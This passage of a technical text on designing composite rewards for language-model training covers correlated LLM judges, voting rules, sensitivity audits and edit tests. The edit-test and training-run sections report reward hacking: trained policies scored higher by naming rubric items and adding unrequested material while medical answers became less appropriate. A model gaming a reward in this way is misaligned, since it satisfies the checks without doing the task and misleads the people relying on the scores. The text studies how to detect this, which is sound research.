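| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 3 models from 3 companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
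| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each pair was the majority opinion of 100 people. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. If they had made the same number of mistakes independently, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The best single judge was right 71.8% of the time, and on two similar datasets the best single judge beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, a developer needs trusted labels to know which judge is best.

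Kohli also tried to improve the panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

The evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different companies makes their judgments less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, reports an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In Kohli's panel, the difference was only about 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of judges from different companies.

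Whether judges make the same mistakes may depend more on similar ability than on a shared maker. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with known correct choices. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between a frontier model and a small open one was just 0.07.

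Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just the three frontier models from different companies was more accurate, at 93.3%, although it was worth only 1.4 independent judges. The effective number counts independent opinions without regard to their accuracy. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual judge even though its 21 configurations were worth only 2.6 independent votes.

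A low measured correlation can also mislead, because an average over all pairs of judges can miss a group that fails together. Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct labels on some response pairs, choosing pairs where a group of judges with a known bias already favored the response that the reversal made wrong. As the share of reversed labels rose to 20%, the correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet decisions supported by at least three quarters of the judges became less reliable, and only 79% of them were correct.

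All these studies used fixed sets of responses. None measured the correlation on responses from a policy trained against the panel, which is the case that matters most for a reward.

### Counting votes instead of scores

Judges may use their scales so differently that averaging their scores makes little sense. A designer can then ask each judge only which response is better and combine the answers by voting.

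*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single judge. The paper trains AI agents to use software tools safely, with four rollouts per task. The judge compares all six pairs of rollouts, and each rollout gets 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie. The total, from 0 to 3, goes into the reward along with up to 2 points for correct format and a penalty for length. The researchers also tried a judge that labeled each rollout appropriate or inappropriate. When all four rollouts got the same label, GRPO had no training signal, whereas comparisons could still separate them. The comparisons gave better results on most safety measures in the experiments.

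However, comparisons have the same drawback as ranks. A rollout that beats the other three gets 3 points whether all four are safe or all four are dangerous.

#### Borda counts and pairwise majorities

Adding up wins in this way is called a *Borda count*. Each judge gives a response one point for every rival ranked below it, and the response with the most points wins. Borda's 18th-century contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, preferred pairwise majorities. By his standard, a response that beats every other in a head-to-head vote, called a *Condorcet winner*, should win.

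The two rules can disagree. Suppose three of five judges rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins the Borda count. But A beats both B and C by three votes to two. If the designer removes C, which every judge ranks below B, A wins under both rules. Whether A or B wins the Borda count therefore depends on whether a poor third response is in the group.

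Whether the Borda count or majority voting is better depends on why the judges disagree. If all five are meant to measure the same quality, two of them ranking A last is evidence against A, and the Borda count uses that evidence. A designer who worries that the result could depend on which other rollouts are in the group may prefer majority voting.

Majorities have a problem of their own, because they can go round in a circle. *TAME* (2026) gives an example with three scores per option, which are treated here as three judges:

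| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Judges 2 and 3 prefer B to A, judges 1 and 3 prefer C to B, and judges 1 and 2 prefer A to C. A system that replaces its current version whenever a majority prefers the new one could cycle from A to B to C and back to A forever, accepting each change as an improvement. A, B and C have the same mean score, so a rule that required a higher mean would accept none of these changes.

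Such cycles should be uncommon when the judges are reasonably accurate. Even if three judges ranked three responses completely at random, only one case in 18 would produce a cycle. But no reward can represent a cycle, since A would have to score higher than C, C higher than B, and B higher than A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that some reward model fits the majority preferences whenever they contain no cycles.

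#### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids all such problems. Suppose there are at least three responses, and the rule must turn any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent overall ranking. Then it can't meet all three of these conditions:

- If every judge prefers X to Y, the overall ranking puts X above Y.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the judges order those two.
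- No single judge always decides the result.

The Borda count fails the second condition, as response C showed. Pairwise majorities meet all three but don't always produce a consistent ranking. Relying on the best judge alone fails the third, but this matters little if that judge is more accurate than the panel.

The theorem concerns rules that use only rankings. It doesn't apply to averaging scores, because scores also show how much better one response is than another. But averaging requires the designer to assume that a point from one judge means the same as a point from another, which brings back the problem of putting scores on a common scale.

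#### A voting method for indexes

Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo developed a way to build a country ranking from votes, and the OECD handbook includes it as a non-compensatory method. Each indicator acts as a voter. The method has three steps:

1. For each pair of countries, add up the weights of the indicators on which the first does better, counting half the weight for a tie.
2. For each possible ranking of all the countries, add up the support for every pair in the order that the ranking puts them.
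3. Choose the ranking with the most support.

This also resolves most cycles. Suppose the three judges in the cycle have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. B then beats A with a support of 0.6, while C beats B and A beats C with 0.7 each. The order A, C, B has the highest total support, 1.8, so the method in effect overrules the weakest majority, which prefers B to A. If the weights are equal, three orders tie.

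Under this method, a weight measures an indicator's importance instead of setting a trade-off. The size of a lead doesn't matter, so a country can't make up for narrow losses on several indicators with a very large lead on one.

That can be the wrong property for a reward. If accuracy, style and safety vote with equal weight on the three responses from the running example, the unsafe response B comes first because it beats both A and C on accuracy and style. Its safety score of 0.30 counts as one lost vote, as would a score of 0.69. A designer could give safety more than half the total weight, but then safety alone would decide every comparison in which the responses differ on it.

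The number of possible rankings also makes an exhaustive search practical only for small groups. Eight rollouts have 40,320 possible orders, and 16 have about 21 trillion.

#### The vote inside a reward model

Many developers use a voting rule without having chosen one. To train an ordinary reward model, they pool comparisons from many people, and the model learns a single score for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when the raters' choices depend on a *hidden context*, something that the reward model can't see, such as a rater's income or the instructions a rater received. They prove that the model then ranks responses by their Borda count,

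$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b} p(a, b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to learn any scores.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. The average user gains 1.2 points, but an answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons with an otherwise identical answer that doesn't, so the reward model learns to score it lower.

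Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, because a comparison doesn't record how much the rater cares. The Borda count does give the same ranking as average benefit when the hidden context only adds random noise of the same kind to every response. A Borda count can also give raters a reason to lie, for example by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last.

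*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains why the comparison with elections is limited. Voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model has a vast range of possible responses. The model also changes as developers collect more data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a case in which the hidden context was the quality being judged. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful of two responses and others chose the more harmless. They trained reward models on each half of the data and on both halves together, then gave these models pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

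| Training data and method | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores, cautious choice | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the data produced a compromise between helpfulness and safety that nobody had chosen. For the last row, the researchers trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each response and used the first percentile of that range as the reward. This roughly halved the preference for harmful responses and lowered agreement on helpfulness by two points. It worked because the raters had disagreed about these responses, so the model had learned a wide range of scores for them. The method would not have helped with a fault that every rater overlooked.

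## Testing whether the reward depends on how it was built

The designer of a composite reward makes choices that could reasonably have gone differently, such as whether to use z-scores or raw scores, a safety weight of 1 or 1.5, and a sum or a product. Some of these choices affect which response wins and others don't, and it is hard to tell which from the formula. Builders of composite indices find out by repeatedly making all the choices at random and checking how the ranking changes.

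### How index builders audit a ranking

Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed this as a check on country rankings. The OECD handbook works through it for the Technology Achievement Index:

1. List every choice that someone could dispute, with the reasonable options for each.
2. Pick one option for each choice at random.
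3. Recompute the index and record each country's rank.
4. Repeat many times, which gives a range of ranks for each country.
5. Calculate how much of the variation comes from each choice.

Step 5 uses two numbers named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let $Y$ be the result of interest, such as one country's rank, and let $X_i$ be one of the choices. The *first-order index* is

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}(E[Y \mid X_i])}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

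This is the formula that Paruolo and colleagues used to measure an indicator's influence, applied to a choice instead of an indicator. It gives the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone agreed on that one choice. The *total-effect index* is

$$S_{Ti} = \frac{E[\text{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

where $X_{-i}$ stands for all the other choices. It gives the share that would remain, on average, if everyone agreed on everything except that choice. When a choice has a much higher total effect than first-order index, it matters mainly in combination with others.

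In the running example, suppose the designer has settled on a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 each for accuracy and style, but is unsure what weight to give safety and what scale to use.

| Safety weight | Raw scores | Z-scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B wins | B wins |
| 1.5 | C wins | B wins |

Let $Y$ be 1 if the unsafe response B wins and 0 otherwise. Its mean over the four cells is 0.75 and its variance is 0.1875. B always wins with a safety weight of 1 and wins half the time with a weight of 1.5. The variance of those two averages is 0.0625, a third of the total, so the weight has a first-order index of one third. The scale also has an index of one third. The remaining third comes from the interaction, because B loses only when the designer uses both the higher weight and raw scores. Each choice therefore has a total effect of two thirds. A designer who starts with z-scores and a weight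 of 1, then changes one choice at a time, will see B win every time and wrongly conclude that neither choice matters.

#### The Technology Achievement Index

The handbook's audit covers 23 countries and five choices: how to normalize, whether to leave out one of the eight indicators, which combination rule to use, how to derive the weights, and which of 20 experts to ask for weights. The combination rules were the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and Munda and Nardo's voting method. The table breaks down the variation in how many places countries moved, on average, from their published ranks.

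| Choice | First-order index | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Leaving out an indicator | 0.148 | 0.435 |
| Combination rule | 0.245 | 0.425 |
| Method of deriving weights | 0.038 | 0.327 |
| Choice of expert | 0.068 | 0.402 |

Countries moved by almost three places on average, though in some runs with the voting method the average was as high as nine. The first-order indices add up to 0.50, so half of the variation comes from combinations of choices. If each choice had been tested alone, the experts would have seemed to have almost no effect. With equal weights, South Korea came fifth under the arithmetic mean, ninth under the voting method and 16th under the geometric mean.

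The handbook concludes that if experts really disagree about all these choices, the index is not a robust measure of technological achievement. The ranking varied much less in a second audit, which kept the arithmetic mean as the aggregation rule throughout. Most of the remaining variation came from the weights, with total effects of 0.62 for the choice of weighting method and 0.59 for the choice of expert. The handbook recommends agreeing on the aggregation rule first.

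The audit's figure for normalization shouldn't reassure reward designers. Under the arithmetic mean, the audit compared min–max scores only with z-scores, not with raw scores. The voting method ignores scale, so normalization can't affect its result. In the running example, switching from raw scores to z-scores was enough to change the winner.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) still publishes an audit like this with its Global Innovation Index. WIPO (2025) reports that every published rank lay within its simulated 90% interval when the auditors varied the missing-data estimates, the weights and the aggregation rule. This result is less reassuring if the intervals are wide. However, Greco and colleagues cite the handbook's finding that the vast majority of indexes have no robustness analysis.

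Passing a robustness test doesn't show that a reward is good. Saisana, Becker and colleagues (2017) point out in *COIN Tool (beta version)* that an index with only one dimension can be very robust without being any better for it. Similarly, a reward made from a single style judge would pass a test of its weights perfectly, because it ranks responses the same way under any positive weight.

### Every possible weighting

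The weights are often the hardest choice to defend. Greco and colleagues describe a method that lets a designer test all possible weights at once. Stochastic multi-attribute acceptability analysis, as it is called, calculates how often each option ranks first across those weights.

For the running example, let $w_y$ be the weight of style and $w_s$ the weight of safety, with accuracy getting the rest of a total of 1. The weighted sums are

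$$A = 0.70, \qquad B = 0.95 - 0.65\,w_s, \qquad C = 0.50 + 0.10\,w_y + 0.45\,w_s$$

B beats A when $w_s$ is below 0.385, and B beats C when $0.10\,w_y + 1.10\,w_s$ is below 0.45. The possible pairs of $w_y$ and $w_s$ form a triangle. If all weightings are equally likely, each response's chance of winning is the fraction of the triangle's area in which it wins, which is 61% for B, 37% for C and just under 2% for A.

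The map of the triangle is more useful than the percentages. B wins under every weighting that gives safety less than 0.35, and C wins under every weighting that gives it more than 0.445. The split between accuracy and style matters only between those two values. The designer can therefore focus on choosing the safety weight.

Drawing the weights uniformly gives safety a third of the total on average. Nothing about the task justifies that, so the 61% doesn't support B. If the designer is sure that safety deserves at least 40%, B never wins and C wins in 98% of the remaining weightings. The percentages also depend on how the designer has divided up the evaluators. If two judges give identical style scores, drawing the four weights uniformly raises B's share from 61% to 75%.

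### Rescoring stored responses

A developer can apply most of the index builders' procedure to a reward with little extra computation if they store each evaluator's score separately. They collect several responses to each of a fixed set of prompts, score them once, and then recombine the stored scores under different scales, weights and rules. The Sobol indices require about $n(k+2)$ recalculations for $k$ choices, with $n$ in the hundreds or low thousands. With five choices and $n = 1{,}000$, that is 7,000 rounds of simple arithmetic and no new calls to a judge. Implicit aggregation does require new calls, because the judge has to read every response again.

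The options tested should be ones the designer would accept, because an absurd option inflates the variation and makes the choice look more important than it is. The test should also exclude combinations that make no sense, such as a geometric mean of z-scores, about half of which are negative.

A useful test counts how often a response's advantage changes sign, as well as how often the top response changes, because GRPO also uses the distances between rewards. When the sign changes, training with one version of the reward encourages a response that training with the other discourages. For example, B's advantage was +1.34 under the plain mean and −0.94 under the geometric mean.

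#### Leaving out one evaluator

Removing one evaluator at a time shows which ones the result depends on. With the plain mean, the running example gives:

| Evaluators | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.683 | B |
| Without accuracy | 0.700 | 0.625 | 0.775 | C |
| Without style | 0.700 | 0.625 | 0.725 | C |
| Without safety | 0.700 | 0.950 | 0.550 | B |

B owes its win equally to the accuracy and style evaluators in a sense, but leaving out either one also raises safety's share of the weight from a third to a half. If the designer keeps safety at a third and gives the missing evaluator's weight to the one that remains, B wins in both cases. The test thus mixes the loss of an evaluator with a change in the weights of the others, so it is worth running both versions.

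The handbook describes a similar test that dropped the two least influential indicators, telephones and electricity, from the Technology Achievement Index. Eighteen of the 23 countries kept their rank, and none moved by more than two places. The handbook suggests that a simpler index could omit both indicators.

It is dangerous to remove an evaluator from a reward just because leaving it out doesn't change how stored responses are ranked. If every stored response passes a safety check, leaving out the check won't change any rankings, but a policy trained without it could learn to produce responses that fail it. Leaving out evaluators can therefore show that one is influential, but not that one is unnecessary.

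### When a stable result misleads

The same problem affects every test that uses stored responses. Suppose a developer's stored responses to a prompt have these scores for accuracy, style and safety:

- 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80
- 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70
- 0.50, 0.50 and 0.60

The top response is best on every evaluator, so it wins under any positive weights and any of the usual means, and an audit would find no change of winner. During training, the model then produces a response that scores 1.00, 1.00 and 0.45. Its arithmetic mean is 0.817, above the top response's 0.80, but its geometric mean is 0.766, which is below it. Whether training favours the new response therefore depends on the rule, and rescoring the old responses would not have revealed this.

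I see no reason to think this is a rare case.

Evaluators often agree about ordinary responses, but training moves the policy toward whatever scores highest, including responses on which they disagree. An audit of ordinary responses can therefore miss those disagreements. To catch more of them, a developer can add responses from earlier training runs and repeat the audit on new rollouts as training proceeds. The developer can also deliberately write the kinds of responses the audit lacks.

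### Editing answers to see what earns reward

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a test of this kind. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in known ways and recorded how much each reward changed. The table gives the average change, in points out of 100, under the combination rules they later used in training.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria in bundles | One score for the whole list | ProRubric |
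|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase is a control because it keeps the meaning. It still moves every reward by about a point, so changes of that size mean little. The summed reward rises substantially when an edit adds a relevant term, but barely falls when an edit deletes the most important advice. If the effects add up, an answer with both edits would gain about 6 points. Bundling the same criteria removes the gain from naming an item, and ProRubric's failure clauses penalize the needless test.

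None of the rewards penalizes the deletion much, not even ProRubric, which is meant to protect critical advice. One possible reason is that if the untrained answer already fails an all-or-nothing bundle, it gets no credit for that bundle, so the deletion can't lower its score there.

The researchers ran a shorter version of the test in the other three fields, where they also added correct and relevant material that nobody had asked for. The last column shows again how appropriateness changed when they trained on the sum.

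| Field | Name an item | Add unrequested material | Appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |

The test correctly singles out medicine but is a poor guide to the other fields. Science has the lowest gains from both edits, yet the second-largest fall in appropriateness. Writing improved, even though extra material earns nearly as much there as in medicine. To check whether the position of the material explained this, the researchers compared adding it at the end with working it into the text. At matched lengths, the reward rose by 41.4 and 40.3 points in medicine and by 19.5 and 18.4 in science, so position hardly mattered. An earlier comparison with unmatched lengths had shown a spread of 31 points between fields, which disappeared once the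 lengths matched. An edit test therefore needs to control the length of the edits.

The researchers also had hindsight, since they chose edits that imitate what trained policies do. A designer who runs the test before training has to guess which shortcuts the policy will find.

Edits can test a single evaluator as well. When the study tested its extra criterion for appropriateness this way, the training judge responded to additions but hardly at all to a deletion. The judge marked the criterion unmet for 54.0% of the untrained model's original answers. Adding rubric terms raised that share to 81.7%, and inserting a mildly inappropriate recommendation raised it to 80.5%. Deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%, about the same as the 56.3% for a paraphrase.

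### From selection to short training runs

An edit test covers only the faults the designer thought of. Best-of-n selection can reveal others because it searches through many responses. The developer samples the responses, picks the one with the highest composite reward under each formula, and compares the winners using a measure that isn't part of the reward. If the formulas choose equally good responses from 4 candidates but not from 64, the choice of formula will probably matter in training too.

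Afrin and Shihab combined this with leaving out evaluators. In their test on school-level maths problems, they formed all 31 possible panels from five judges and had each panel choose among the same candidates. They increased the number of candidates from 2 to 32, always keeping the earlier ones, so that luck in sampling could not explain a difference between panels. The full panel chose correct answers slightly more often than single judges did, and its scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers by 0.107 less on the study's common scale. A developer who looked only at the winning scores might have thought the single judges were finding better answers.

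Selection can only find what the current policy already produces, so the last step is to train. Short runs may be enough to compare formulas. In the medical study, most of the drop in appropriateness under the sum came in the first 50 of 300 steps. By then the score was down to 35.9, compared with 50.3 under ProRubric. At every later checkpoint, all three models trained on the sum scored below all three trained with ProRubric. A 50-step run would therefore have been enough to identify the better rule. But ProRubric would have looked nearly harmless at that point, and its models finished at 35.3.

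#### A Sobol analysis of training runs

Developers can apply the Sobol formulas to trained models too, if they vary several choices together. The maths experiment by Liu and colleagues on length bonuses did this. It covered four weights for the bonus, two ways of normalizing (GRPO and GDPO), and two rules for paying it, always or only for correct answers. Treating its 16 results on the AIME benchmark as equally likely gives these indices:

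| Choice | Overlong answers, first-order | Overlong answers, total | Accuracy, first-order | Accuracy, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus always, or only if correct | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Weight of the bonus | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| GRPO or GDPO | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Making the bonus conditional mattered far more than cutting its weight to a quarter. The smaller figures are less reliable because random differences between training runs also count as variation here. The result applies only to the options tested. For example, a bonus weight of 0.01 would surely have made the weight look more important.

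None of the developers' recipes described earlier included a comparable grid of tests across weights, scales and rules, though developers may run such tests without publishing them.

### Checking for errors that the judges share

Rescoring takes the evaluators' scores as given. If all the evaluators overrate the same responses, every formula may select the same wrong winner, and there will be no disagreement among the evaluators to reveal the error. Detecting it requires an *anchor*, a measure of quality from outside the panel, such as a human rating or a stronger evaluator.

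An anchor has errors too, and these look exactly like errors that the panel shares, because subtracting the anchor's score from the panel's leaves the panel's error minus the anchor's. If the two errors are independent, with variances $v$ and $\tau^2$, the difference has a variance of $v + \tau^2$. Suppose the panel's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the anchor's 0.2. The variance of the panel's errors is 0.01, but the developer measures 0.05 and attributes all of it to the judges, although 0.04 comes from the anchor.

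Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two anchors. For each of $m$ prompts, the developer takes two responses and calculates how much the gap between panel and anchor changes from one response to the other. Call this change $\Delta^{(1)}$ for one anchor and $\Delta^{(2)}$ for the other. The estimate is

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_i^{(1)} \Delta_i^{(2)}$$

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels any constant bias for that prompt, which GRPO would ignore anyway. Multiplying the two changes cancels the anchors' errors on average, as long as they are unrelated to each other and to the panel's error. The panel's error remains because it alone appears in both factors. The denominator includes a 2 because the difference between two independent errors has twice the variance of one.

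In simulations with a true variance of 0.625, the two-anchor estimate was always within 0.002 of that value, however noisy the anchors were. Suitable anchors are harder to find outside simulations. Afrin and Shihab compared two anchors from different model families, and the anchors' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation suggests that at least one anchor was probably not measuring quality on the open-ended prompts.

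Anchors that share the panel's bias are worse than noisy ones. If the judges and both anchors overrate long answers by the same amount, the error cancels and the estimate is zero. Two more language models are therefore a poor choice of anchors. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge.

The check also needs a lot of data if the developer wants a guarantee rather than an estimate. On the maths problems, with 80 pairs of responses, the typical estimate was 0.017 and the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. That allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. Maths is also the easy case, because a program could check those answers exactly, which makes a second anchor unnecessary. The check is needed for open-ended prompts,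 where the anchors disagreed.
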